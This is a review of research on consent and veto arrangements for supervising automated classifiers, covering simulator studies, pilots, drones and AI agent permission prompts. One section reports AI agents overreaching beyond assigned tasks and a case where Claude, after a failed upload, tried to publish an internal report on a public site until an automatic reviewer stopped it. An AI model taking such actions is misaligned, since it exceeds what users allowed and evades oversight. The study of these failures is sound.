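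| Group | Average time to correct repair order | Average time oxygen was out of range | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 28.3 s | 142.5 s | 6 of 14 (42.9%) |
| Recommendation | 28.5 s | 137.6 s | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Consent | 20.9 s | 103.1 s | 5 of 14 (35.7%) |

In the manual group, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the extra fault correctly, so it was not an especially hard one.

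### What the students gained from the software

While the software was right, it helped all three aided groups. Their first repair order was correct about 100% of the time, compared with 91% in the manual group. They also found faults faster and reported less mental effort. The consent group benefited most. It was the quickest to order repairs, and it immediately got better at a side task, recording the carbon dioxide level once a minute. The other two aided groups improved at it more slowly.

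The consent group also kept the oxygen level within its limits better than the diagnosis group did. This is unsurprising, because the consent group's software controlled the oxygen during the repair, while the diagnosis group had to control it by hand.

These gains outweighed the harm from the single wrong diagnosis, if every fault counts equally. Across the 19 faults in the three middle blocks, the average aided student would have ordered the right repair first about 18.6 times, compared with about 17.3 times for the average student in the manual group. The software alone was right 18 times. The aided students did slightly better than the software because they corrected its one error more than half the time and hardly ever changed a correct diagnosis.

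If students always accepted the software's correct diagnoses and followed 43% of its wrong ones, as the three aided groups did on average, they would beat the manual group's 91% as long as the software was right more than about 79% of the time. The real threshold is probably lower, since people who often see a machine fail are likely to check it more carefully.

The software's help with repairs may have weakened some students' manual skills. When all the students returned to manual work in the last block, those from the diagnosis and recommendation groups kept the oxygen level steadier than they had at the start. Students from the consent group did slightly worse than they had at the start, apparently because they had not practised, though their ability to diagnose faults did not suffer. Manzey and colleagues describe the evidence as weak, but it suggests a problem for consent arrangements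 in particular, because an operator who refuses consent may have to do the job by hand with little recent practice.

### Faster confirmation and skipped checks

The consent group ordered the repair about seven seconds sooner on average. All three aided groups received identical diagnoses, so the consent group had no obvious reason to need less time to judge them. Manzey and colleagues infer that its members accepted diagnoses more quickly and checked them less.

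Part of the difference may be time spent using a menu. The researchers measured the time from the alarm to the first repair order. Students in the diagnosis and recommendation groups had to pick that order from a menu, while students in the consent group only had to confirm. This measure can't distinguish a few seconds of menu use from a few seconds of extra thought.

What the students looked at gives better evidence of reduced checking. On average, the aided students opened 93.5% of the readings they needed, and the groups did not differ significantly overall. On the most complex faults, however, the consent group completed significantly fewer of the necessary steps than the other two groups. Its members usually opened the readings but skipped the two interventions that would have settled the diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues note that the consent group never had to operate the system after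 ordering a repair, and suggest that the habit of leaving operation to the software carried over to checking.

This result translates easily to other classifiers. Operators may verify under any arrangement if it takes one click, but when it takes more work, such as opening a bag or calling a patient back for a second scan, a button that completes the whole job at once could tempt them to skip it.

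Skipped checks don't explain most of the errors, however. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the error spent more time on each reading than they had before, presumably because they noticed that something didn't fit. Those who missed it spent no more time per reading than they had on correct diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues suspect that these students checked the readings without taking in what they saw, and a second experiment supported this.

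A log of an operator's clicks is poor evidence that they checked carefully. If an airport required its officers to open a second X-ray angle before confirming a search, every record would show that they had opened it, but some officers would still approve a label that the second angle plainly contradicts.

### What groups of 14 can show

Five students in the consent group followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with six in the diagnosis group and seven in the recommendation group. The groups would have been equal if one more student in the consent group and one fewer in the recommendation group had followed it. Manzey and colleagues found no significant difference and concluded that commission errors occurred regardless of the degree of automation.

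The data are too weak to support that conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the consent and diagnosis groups runs from about 38 percentage points fewer errors with consent to about 26 points more. The results are therefore consistent with consent halving the error rate or raising it by half. If 40% of people followed a wrong output under one arrangement and 60% under another, researchers testing 14 people per group would detect the difference less than one time in five. They would need about 97 people per group to detect it four times in five.

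Each student also received only one wrong diagnosis, so chance strongly influenced the result. Error rates with this kind of software have varied widely even under similar arrangements. In earlier experiments with a simulated life-support system, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, which used only the consent version, about 20% of the students who had not previously seen the software fail followed the wrong diagnosis.

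The experiment does show that when the software was wrong, it made students more likely to err. Across the aided groups, 18 of 42 students got the extra fault wrong, compared with one of 14 in the manual group. If the software had made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. All the students could diagnose faults by hand and had done so for a whole block earlier the same day.

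The participants were students who used the software for a couple of hours. Operators at work use a system for months or years, so their trust in it and their checking habits could develop quite differently.

### The same simulator after a night without sleep

Another experiment used the same simulator with 32 engineering students and compared only the diagnosis and consent versions. Each student took part once during the day and once between four and eight in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. The software made its only wrong diagnosis near the end of the second session, which was during the day for half of the students and at night for the rest.

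These students relied on the machine less at night, although tired operators might be expected to rely on it more. They took longer to check diagnoses (22.7 seconds, compared with 19.6 during the day) and opened more of the necessary readings (97%, compared with 92%). Seven of the 16 students who were given the wrong diagnosis during the day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who were given it at night. They may have checked more carefully because they knew they were tired, or to keep themselves awake.

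The consent version again had no detectable effect on how many people followed the wrong diagnosis. This time it also did not significantly reduce checking, which weakens the earlier evidence that people check less when their consent starts the whole process. Each version was used by 16 students, half of whom encountered the wrong diagnosis at night, so the experiment was even less able than the first to detect a difference in errors.

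Incomplete checking played a larger part in the errors in this experiment than in the first. During the day, students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened an average of 61.5% of the necessary readings, while those who caught it had opened all of them.

Tired students were more cautious, but they reported more effort and responded more slowly to a second task. With the consent version, they diagnosed faults as quickly at night as during the day, but they had more trouble when the software was taken away. These results don't show that exhausted staff make better overseers. Still, error rates with the same consent screen varied greatly depending on whether the students were tired, and these differences were larger than any between the arrangements.

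### Advice about facts and advice about actions

Before these experiments, there was good reason to expect that more complete automation would lead to more errors. Several earlier studies had compared aids that provide information with aids that also recommend what to do.

In *Status or Recommendation*, Crocoll and Coury (1990) had people identify aircraft using an imperfect aid. Wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong information about an aircraft's status.

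In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) studied pilots whose aircraft gathered ice in flight. Ice on the wings calls for a different response from ice on the tailplane. One aid showed the pilots where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary, both aids led to better decisions than no aid when they were accurate and worse decisions when they were not. Inaccurate advice did more damage when it included a recommended action. The pilots could feel from the aircraft's movements that something was wrong, but often followed the advice anyway.

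*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) compared an aid that organised information with three that supported the decision itself to different degrees. All four helped when they were correct, but when they were wrong, accuracy fell most with the aid that recommended a single decision as the best.

These experiments compare kinds of advice, so they are only indirect evidence about consent. But a consent prompt is about as specific as advice can be, because it presents a finished decision that needs only approval. If specific advice is harder to reject, moving from suggestion to consent could make commission errors more common, even though the operator still makes the final decision.

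In the life-support experiment, the recommendation group did not do clearly worse than the diagnosis group, perhaps because the groups were too small. It may also matter that the repair followed directly from the diagnosis, so a student who believed the wrong diagnosis would order the wrong repair with or without a list of actions. With many classifiers, the action similarly follows from the label. Once a security officer accepts the label "dangerous", there is little left to decide about searching the bag, so removing the recommendation and keeping the label would probably change few decisions. Showing the relevant part of the image without any label would be a greater change.

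The icing study counts against this explanation, because the response there also depended on the type of ice, and the recommended action still made things worse. Its pilots had to respond under time pressure. A pilot who sees only "tailplane" must recall the correct response, and may notice while doing so that the aircraft feels wrong. This is a guess, and there are too few published comparisons to test it.

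### Why pilots consented to the wrong plans

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) studied how consent fails among experienced professionals. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control). Each descent contained a different conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse or intervene. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation go ahead, especially when they were short of time.

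The conflicts were of two kinds, which Olson and Sarter (1999) had set out earlier in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong. A clearance might tell a pilot to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one, or break another rule of the flight. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is fine but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot does not expect. It may do too little, too much, or the right thing in an undesirable way.

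Pilots missed implementation conflicts more often than goal conflicts, and were most likely to miss them when the automation did more than they expected. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, attributes this to how pilots monitor. They no longer scan all their instruments but check particular indications to confirm that the aircraft is doing what they intended, so they have no reason to look where an unexpected extra action would show up.

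Some flight computers, for example, delete all the altitude restrictions on a descent when the pilot changes the landing runway, because the old restrictions may no longer apply. A pilot who enters the new runway will check that it appears, and that check succeeds even though the restrictions are gone. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page they needed still missed the error, because the page was crowded with similar-looking numbers.

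Olson and Sarter attribute the failures to poor feedback from the automation and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. Olson (1999) also reports, in a dissertation that appears to cover the same research, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, that pilots were worse at detecting conflicts if they had high trust in air traffic control or low trust in the automation. The first finding makes sense, since a pilot who trusts the controller has less reason to question a clearance. The second is odd, because distrust ought to make people check more. Perhaps pilots who distrusted the automation also understood it less well.

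The experiment showed that professionals can approve a plan without understanding it, but every pilot in it worked by consent, so it cannot show whether they would have caught more conflicts under another arrangement. The 206 pilots who answered the survey in *Automation management strategies* strongly preferred working by consent.

How this applies to an ordinary classifier depends on what the approval covers. An officer who confirms the label "dangerous" when it is wrong faces something like a goal conflict, and the image contains evidence about the label. If the same button press also sends the passenger's name to the police, the officer needs to know that too, but can't learn it from the image.

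### Permission prompts for AI agents

The consent arrangement most people now encounter is probably the permission prompt of an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as email, a browser or a payment service. Before the agent sends a message or deletes a file, it shows the user the proposed action and waits for them to allow or deny it.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people with no professional background in software. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, including inbox tasks and a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were needed for the tasks the user had assigned. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond those tasks, for example by reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

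One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model automatically allowed eight necessary actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all the overreach. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| How the agent got permission | Participants | Overreach prompts approved |
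|---|---|---|
| User decided on every action | 34 | 96 of 238 (40.3%) |
| Model allowed some, user decided on the rest | 44 | 142 of 308 (46.1%) |
| User's own rules, with prompts for "ask" | 35 | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |

Participants who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the overreach and only about 6% of the necessary actions. If necessary actions count as right and overreach as wrong, the agent's proposals were right 61% of the time, and requiring human consent raised the share of correct decisions to about 81%. The test made it easy for consent to help, because more than a third of the proposals were overreach. At the same blocking rates, consent would block more necessary actions than unnecessary ones if overreach fell below about 9% of proposals.

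Concentrating the prompts on doubtful actions did not make people stricter. The second group received only ten prompts, seven of them for overreaching actions, but approved a slightly larger share of overreaching actions than people who received 18 prompts.

In the third group, participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was already working. They then approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, and most of the overreach that went through had their explicit approval. The 66.8% is not directly comparable with the other two figures because it excludes actions that participants had already allowed or forbidden by rule. Yan also recruited some participants for this group after random assignment had ended, although the initial random sample showed a similar pattern of weaker blocking. Participants in all three groups reported a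 high degree of control, including those who let the most overreach through.

Approval rates varied widely between actions. When users decided on every action, 30 of 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling. Excluding the airport call lowers their approval rate for overreach from 40% to 32%. The money and accounts were imaginary, and participants spent about eight seconds on each decision on average, so people might be more careful with their own bank records.

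### Approval rates in a coding agent

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing software and running commands on the user's computer. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), users approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for larger pieces of work.

Most commands are safe, so the 97% alone does not show over-reliance. Anthropic therefore ran a test with a known wrong answer. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

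Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a classifier that examines each command in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed. If either the reviewer or the tester could have blocked a command, together they would have caught 89.6%, so the human check would have added almost nothing. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic reviewer the default for most individual and team subscribers.

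Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was announcing a product that replaces the prompts. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where none of their own code was at risk. Still, a catch rate of 13.6% for clearly dangerous commands is very low, and the decline over a session fits what Anthropic calls "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

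Yan's participants caught far more than the testers did, about 60% when they decided on every action. This may have been because they read descriptions in everyday language, saw only 18 prompts and encountered overreach often, while the testers had to notice one dangerous command among many technical ones.

### How approving an action differs from approving a classification

Approval of overreach is an imperfect measure of over-reliance, because whether an agent's action is wrong often depends on what the user wants. In the life-support simulator, the software's diagnosis was right or wrong whatever the student thought of it. But a user who sees an offer for a $25 lounge pass may decide that they want it. Yan counted the purchase as overreach because the assigned task did not include it. Of the 34 participants who decided on every action, 11 approved it, and some of them may have been happy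 to buy the pass. Approving one of Anthropic's dangerous commands is closer to a clear error.

An operator can check a label against an image or a set of readings that already exist, but a user checking an action has to predict what it will do, the task at which Olson and Sarter's pilots did worst. A command may delete more files than its name suggests, just as changing the runway may delete altitude restrictions. The prompt describes the action, but the action's side effects depend on the state of the user's computer or accounts.

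Refusal also works differently for agents. When a security officer rejects the label on a bag, the decision about that bag is over, but an agent that cannot carry out one action usually looks for another way to finish its task. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The automatic reviewer stopped it. A user who had approved the upload would have needed to notice, at the next prompt, that the report was now about to leave the company.

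## What changes when the classifier acts unless the operator vetoes it?

A veto arrangement keeps cases moving because the classifier's outputs don't need approval. But this means outputs take effect even if nobody has looked at them. It is less clear whether operators who do look catch fewer errors under a veto than under consent. The few relevant experiments have conflicting results, and in most of them other things differed besides the arrangement.

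### Silence and the countdown

When an operator can't keep up, decisions queue under a consent arrangement but take effect unchecked under a veto arrangement. Suppose an airport scanner produces a result every four seconds and an officer needs six seconds to check one. The officer can check 10 bags a minute, but 15 arrive. If every bag needs the officer's consent, the queue grows by five bags a minute, and someone soon opens another lane. If the officer only has a veto, the scanner routes five bags a minute unchecked. No queue forms, so the lane appears to be running well.

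This officer can examine at most two-thirds of the bags. Unless the officer is good at picking out the doubtful ones, the checks add at most two-thirds of the accuracy that checking every bag would add. A longer countdown would not help, because the officer falls further behind with every bag. The extra time would help if the bags came in bursts, because the officer could catch up during the quiet periods.

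The countdown also changes the effect of hesitation. If an officer can't decide about a bag, the bag waits under consent, but under a veto the scanner's decision takes effect when the countdown ends. Some designs include a hold button that restarts the countdown, but the officer has to realise in time that the bag needs a longer look.

A consent prompt also makes the operator respond to every case, even if they press the button carelessly. With a veto, the operator can do nothing for an hour without anything going visibly wrong. Nobody tells them which outputs are doubtful, so they have to notice errors unprompted. If they miss one, a record that they did not intervene does little to establish who is to blame.

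Mitchell and colleagues mention the US Army's Patriot missile system, which crews often ran in highly automated modes equivalent to a veto arrangement. During the Iraq war, the system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. These accidents show how much can depend on a veto, but not whether the crews would have refused to fire if the system had needed their consent.

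### Operators who used the time to check

The most favourable evidence for a veto comes from *Automated Fault-Management in a Simulated Spaceflight Micro-World* (Lorenz and colleagues, 2002). The study used an earlier version of the life-support simulator in which Manzey and colleagues later compared suggestion and consent. At the lowest level of automation, operators had a computerised guide to finding faults. At the middle level, software diagnosed the fault and recommended a recovery plan, which the operator carried out. At the highest level, the software also carried out the plan unless the operator vetoed it. In a tenth of the trials, the software failed completely, and operators had to find the fault without it.

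While the software worked, it made diagnoses faster and more accurate and reduced the operators' workload. When it failed, operators took longer to find faults, but the delay was smaller at the highest level than at the middle one. Lorenz and colleagues had not expected this difference. Records of which readings the operators opened suggested that it arose because operators with a veto, who did not have to carry out the repair, used the free time to assess the fault for themselves.

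Manzey and colleagues point out two problems with this comparison. The veto came with a fixed time interval, so time pressure differed between levels of automation. The operators also improved a lot with practice, which makes it hard to tell how much the level of automation contributed.

The fixed interval might explain why these operators checked more, while the consent group in the later experiment skipped some of the harder checks. When the repair waits for consent, an operator can start it sooner by checking less. During a fixed countdown, checking the readings doesn't delay the repair. This is only a guess, because Lorenz and colleagues describe the software's plan as subject to "approval or veto", so their operators may have been able to end the wait early.

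Operators can also recognise a complete software failure more easily than a wrong label that looks normal. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a veto arrangement can leave people able to take over than that they will veto the classifier's decisions when they should.

### Eight wrongly destroyed targets

Mitchell and colleagues came to a less favourable view in their drone experiment. They report in their summary that the veto display performed best on several measures but had more cases of drones destroying friendly targets. The counts of these cases are very small.

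Twelve people took part, three with each of the four versions. Nine were serving US Air Force officers or members of an officer training corps. Each participant supervised four simulated drones in two half-hour missions, one with seven changes of plan and one with 13. Some changes removed a target from the orders. A red message and an audible alert announced the change, and any later attack on that target counted as an error. There were nominally two chances for this error in the calmer mission and three in the busier one.

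The participants made eight such errors, and the differences between the four versions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.878). Each version's three users had about 15 opportunities to make one between them, so one inattentive person could have produced most of a version's errors. Operators who armed and fired every weapon by hand, with the simplest display, also tended to make more errors than those with the two intermediate versions. If the veto caused the errors, the fully manual group should have done better.

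The pace of the mission mattered more. One error occurred in the calmer mission (about 4% of the chances for error) and seven in the busier one (about 19%), a statistically significant difference (p = 0.034).

Mitchell and colleagues suspect that operators were complacent and let the computer fire without watching it closely. Some of their other observations count against this. Operators with the veto best understood the current situation, as judged by how they handled threats and waiting drones. They correctly cancelled an attack 13 times, but used the veto box only five times. The other eight times, they removed the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps. An operator who responds to the message this way doesn't need the veto box.

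The box appeared before every arming and every firing, so an operator with 19 targets in a mission could see up to 38 boxes in half an hour. Nearly all of them were for attacks that should go ahead, and a veto window that opens for every action draws no particular attention to the wrong actions.

Drones spent the least total time waiting for attention with the veto version. In the busier mission, its users also scored significantly higher than those whose software recommended timetable changes, but not significantly higher than users of the other two versions. The recommendations distracted operators, who kept requesting new deadlines while other drones waited.

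Watching the computer also took effort. Mitchell and colleagues measured spare attention by how quickly operators answered questions from a simulated commander. Operators with the veto were not detectably quicker than those who did all the arming and firing by hand, even though the software did both jobs for them.

Mitchell and colleagues left out a consent version because they considered it too similar to a veto, so their results cannot show whether the two are similar. The drones' errors also differed from a classifier's. The drones followed outdated orders when the operator had already received a message about the change, whereas a classifier might mistake a friendly vehicle for an enemy.

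### Consent and veto on the same images

Direct comparisons of consent and veto come from other drone simulations. In *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) found that participants completed missions more efficiently and were more aware of the situation under consent than under a veto. According to Mitchell and colleagues, consent also produced better performance than manual control. In a 2004 study, Ruff and other colleagues again found poorer performance under a veto, along with a higher workload.

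Reynolds (2009), in *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences*, expected a similar result but found no significant differences. The task was close to pure classification. A simulated drone photographed ground vehicles at 15 points along its route, and software with 80% reliability put red boxes around those it identified as threats. The 24 participants, all students, could correct the boxes before accepting or rejecting an image. Each worked under both arrangements. Under consent, an image waited until the student processed it. Under the veto, the software processed it after 15 seconds unless the student did so first or pressed a hold button to restart the countdown.

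The students handled 95.5% of the images correctly under consent and 95.6% under the veto. The comparison is fairly precise despite the small number of participants, because each student worked under both arrangements. The data are consistent with a true difference of up to about two percentage points in either direction, or roughly a tenth of the software's mistakes. The students must have corrected more than three-quarters of those mistakes under both arrangements.

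However, the two arrangements Reynolds compared hardly differed in practice, because students nearly always decided before the countdown ended. They needed less than four seconds per image on average, and none let the countdown run out more than once. Many regarded the automatic processing as a nuisance, and a $100 prize for the best performer gave students a reason to stay alert. Most images were easy to judge at a glance, and looking longer at the few unclear ones didn't help.

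The countdown probably ran out more often in an earlier experiment by Wasson (2005), which used the same mission with a prize of only $20. According to Reynolds, Wasson's participants were 89% accurate under consent and 88% under the veto, and they took 6.0 seconds per image under the veto compared with 4.6 under consent.

Participants may have left some images to the 15-second countdown, which could explain the differences in both time and accuracy. If those images account for the whole difference in time, they made up roughly 13% of the total. Checking raised accuracy from the software's 80% to 89%, so checking only 87% of the images should raise it by about 7.8 points, to 87.8%. That is almost exactly the accuracy Wasson found, although a one-point difference in accuracy could also be chance.

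On this reading, when people working under the veto looked at an image, they judged it as well as people working under consent did, and the small loss came from images they did not look at.

### Too early or too late

The drone students could see all the evidence as soon as an image appeared, but in other settings evidence arrives gradually while the chance to prevent harm shrinks. Dekker and Woods (1999) argue in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* that this puts anyone who manages by exception in a double bind.

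One study examined proposed air traffic rules that would let aircraft choose their own routes, with controllers stepping in only when something went wrong. Although this is supervisory control rather than classification, the controllers resemble operators with a veto, because traffic carries on unless they stop it. Four experienced controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher worked together through a simulated incident in which an aircraft lost its radio just after reporting that it was starting to climb. Its altitude information was no longer reliable, and it was near a point where two streams of traffic crossed.

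One controller wanted to take control of all the incoming aircraft at once and keep them five miles apart. Others objected that this would be a "mad scramble" and might require twice the necessary space. Asking every pilot to announce manoeuvres in advance would flood the controller with messages. Taking control of only the nearest aircraft would leave those behind them free to turn, which could make matters worse. A general warning seemed of little use when nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. Eventually, one controller asked whether they had to do anything.

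Dekker and Woods conclude that early intervention by an air traffic controller is hard to justify because the evidence is still thin. It has to cover many aircraft, since nobody yet knows which are in danger, and it disrupts traffic and overloads the controller. Late intervention is better informed but hard to carry out, because the controller takes over while the situation is getting worse, and time spent assessing the problem leaves less time to solve it.

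The same argument applies to a single classification. Suppose a system labels an approaching aircraft as hostile. Let q be the probability that the label is wrong, given the evidence so far, and s the probability that a veto would still prevent the harm. If a wrong action does harm H and a needless veto costs C, a veto is worthwhile when

q × s × H > (1 − q) × C

As the operator waits, q rises if the label really is wrong, but s falls. With H = 10 and C = 1, the balance could change like this:

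| Moment | Probability that the label is wrong | Probability that a veto still works | Expected harm prevented | Expected cost of a needless veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5% | 100% | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Middle | 30% | 80% | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Late | 60% | 5% | 0.3 | 0.4 |

In the example, a veto is worthwhile only between the early and late moments, when the operator can both justify it and carry it out. Dekker and Woods's claim that training and experience can't remove the bind therefore seems too strong. But the period for a useful veto may be short, and it disappears if the evidence arrives too slowly or the action becomes irreversible too soon. A longer countdown helps only if useful evidence arrives during the extra time.

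An alarm that tells the operator when to step in doesn't remove the difficulty, according to Dekker and Woods, because someone has to choose its threshold. An early alarm produces many warnings about problems that would have resolved themselves, while a late one makes the operator take over just as things are getting difficult. They would rather have the machine continuously show how much trouble it is having, so that the operator can investigate before a crisis. A classifier could do something similar by displaying how its confidence changes as an aircraft approaches.

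They also doubt that operators would learn the right moment from experience. After a successful early intervention, nobody knows whether the problem would have occurred, so operators may gradually wait longer until a narrow escape makes them step in early again. Vetoes in general have the same problem. An operator who cancels a missile launch may never learn whether the target was hostile, although an officer who sends a bag to search against the scanner's advice does find out what was in it.

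A 1976 report on automated steelworks, which Dekker and Woods cite, describes the opposite tendency. Supervisors often let problems escalate because they could see little of what the automation was doing and did not know how their own actions would interfere with its corrections.

The air traffic study involved six people, a static radar picture and no time limit, and included no consent arrangement for comparison. It describes in detail why stepping in is difficult, but it can't show how often operators with a veto would act too late. Dekker and Woods report that other simulated incidents, such as thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure, raised the same conflict.

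### The dispute over the degree of automation

There is more research on how operators are affected as machines take over more of the work in general. Moving from consent to veto raises the degree of automation because the machine no longer needs approval to act.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) found that as the degree of automation increased, people and machines performed better together in routine operation, and workload tended to fall. When the automation failed, however, a higher degree led to worse performance, and operators were less aware of the situation. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The meta-analysis tested many researchers' expectation that a medium degree of automation would work best, because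 it would relieve operators of some work while keeping them involved enough to take over if the machine failed.

The harm was most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. A suggestion arrangement crosses this boundary if the software proposes a response as well as a label. Consent and veto arrangements both cross it, because the machine has already chosen what to do. If the meta-analysis is right about the boundary, much of the harm may already be present under consent, and moving from consent to veto may add less. This is an inference, because the 18 experiments do not isolate that move.

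Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) questioned whether the trade-off exists outside simplified laboratory tasks. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, they studied professional operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator and did not find it.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) replied in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They objected to the nuclear study's kind of automation and its measure of situation awareness, and suspected that it had too few participants to detect the lumberjack effect. They also noted that the study did not measure routine performance and that the operators' own ratings gave the effect some support.

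The objection about routine performance is serious, because a study that measures only one side of a trade-off can't show that the trade-off is absent. But the reply doesn't show that the effect occurs in real control rooms either. The students in Manzey and colleagues' study had learned a simplified system shortly before the software misled them, whereas a licensed plant operator has years of training and may notice a failure much sooner.

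Results also vary between individual experiments, which the average doesn't show. Manzey and colleagues found no clear increase in commission errors with a higher degree of automation, and in Lorenz and colleagues' experiment, operators coped better with a failure at the highest level of automation than at the middle one. Designers therefore can't choose between consent and veto based on the meta-analysis alone.

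### What operators prefer

Survey answers from 206 airline pilots favoured consent, and the reason the pilots gave most often was control. Their preference shifted towards a veto when time was short, workload was high or the task was less critical. Of the pilots, 78.2% said that automation had surprised them at some point. Many found it too easy or too difficult to override, or both.

Pilots therefore favour a veto when operators seem most likely to miss an error. Olson and Sarter's pilots missed more conflicts when they were short of time, and seven of the eight targets wrongly destroyed in the drone experiment were destroyed during the busier mission. The preference can still be sensible, because a pilot who is too busy to give consent also delays correct actions, and on an unimportant task that delay may do more harm than an occasional mistake.

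Software developers have similar preferences. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked developers at Microsoft where they did and did not want AI in their work. They analyzed 1,535 responses from 448 people. Three language models sorted the responses by the most autonomy the respondent would allow AI, and two researchers checked a sample.

In 74% of the responses, developers would go no further than consent. In another 10%, they accepted AI that acts unless they veto it, and in 16% they accepted full automation. Full automation may have been more common than a veto because some people see little point in a veto they do not expect to use. The method could also explain the difference, since developers wrote freely about their work and may not have mentioned a veto they would have wanted. The researchers counted responses that fell between two levels, about 8% of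 the total, at the lower level.

Developers were more willing to replace consent with a veto on demanding tasks and less willing on tasks they identified with. The effect of demand was modest. If a typical developer would give up mandatory approval in 26% of cases, they would do so in roughly 30% when the task was one standard deviation more demanding. Developers who had more experience with AI or were more comfortable with risk were also more willing to accept a veto. Feeling more accountable for a task had no clear effect on whether developers would accept a veto, although it made them less willing to let AI produce the work in the first place.

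In *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026), participants tried the arrangements before judging them, whereas both surveys asked people to judge arrangements in general. The prototype recognised a medicine container and recorded that the user had taken the medicine. In one version, the user confirmed the result before the system recorded it. In another, the system recorded it immediately and offered an undo button. The fully automatic version also started the recognition itself and offered no routine way to undo the record. With each version, participants used empty containers or placebos to act out an on-time dose, a delayed dose and a mix-up of medicines.

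The average ratings below are on a scale from 1 to 5. Higher is better except for interruption, where a higher score means the system felt more intrusive. Thirty-two people tried all three versions, and 27 of them answered every question on control and trust.

| | Confirmation | Automatic with undo | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and control | 3.86 | 4.01 | 3.14 |
| Trust and reliance | 3.86 | 4.00 | 3.72 |
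| Safety and reassurance | 4.22 | 4.09 | 3.22 |
| Overall satisfaction | 4.06 | 4.31 | 3.22 |
| Interruption | 3.06 | 3.31 | 2.62 |
| People who ranked it first | 12 | 17 | 3 |

Participants clearly preferred both confirmation and undo to full automation, even though full automation interrupted them least, so avoiding interruptions was not their only concern. Undo ranked slightly higher than confirmation, but the difference was not statistically significant.

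You and Zhou used the same recognition process in all three versions and did not measure how often users caught a wrong record. A participant could feel in control with an undo button and still overlook the mistakes it was meant to correct. Yan's study of AI agents is a reason for caution, because the people who let the most overreach through reported as much control as the others.

Undo also differs from a veto before the action because it has no countdown. A user who notices a mistake an hour later can still correct the record if the system allows it, but until then the record is wrong and someone may act on it. A person who forgot a tablet might skip it because the system shows it as taken. For routine actions with serious consequences, such as recording a dose, You and Zhou suggest undo. They suggest explicit confirmation for rare, high-risk actions, such as changing a prescription.

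## Why do operators follow wrong outputs, even after checking?

Operators follow wrong outputs for at least four reasons. Some do not check, or check only in part. Others look at the contrary evidence without taking it in, and a few notice it but trust the machine anyway. An output can also lower the amount of evidence an operator requires, so that an unclear image seems sufficient once the machine has labelled it. The final decision is the same in all four cases, so to tell them apart, researchers have to find out what operators looked at and how they interpreted it.

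### Questions straight after the decision

In Manzey and colleagues' first life-support experiment, most of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to reject it. The researchers ran a second experiment to find out how such students interpret the readings. They stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, then asked which fault the software had named, which readings the student had opened, and how the critical readings related to one another.

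All 88 students used the consent version of the software. They expected five half-hour blocks, but the session ended after one block for half of them and after four for the rest, so they could not tell when the last fault was coming.

Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis:

| What the student did | Students | Share of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Did not open all the necessary readings | 6 | 55% |
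| Opened them all but could not report them correctly | 4 | 36% |
| Opened them all, reported them correctly and still followed the software | 1 | 9% |

Three of the four students who could not report the readings said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, which would have fitted the software's diagnosis. The flow was actually much lower. The fourth could not recall how two readings related, although the log recorded that the student had opened both. The one student who knew that the readings contradicted the software gave no clear reason for following it.

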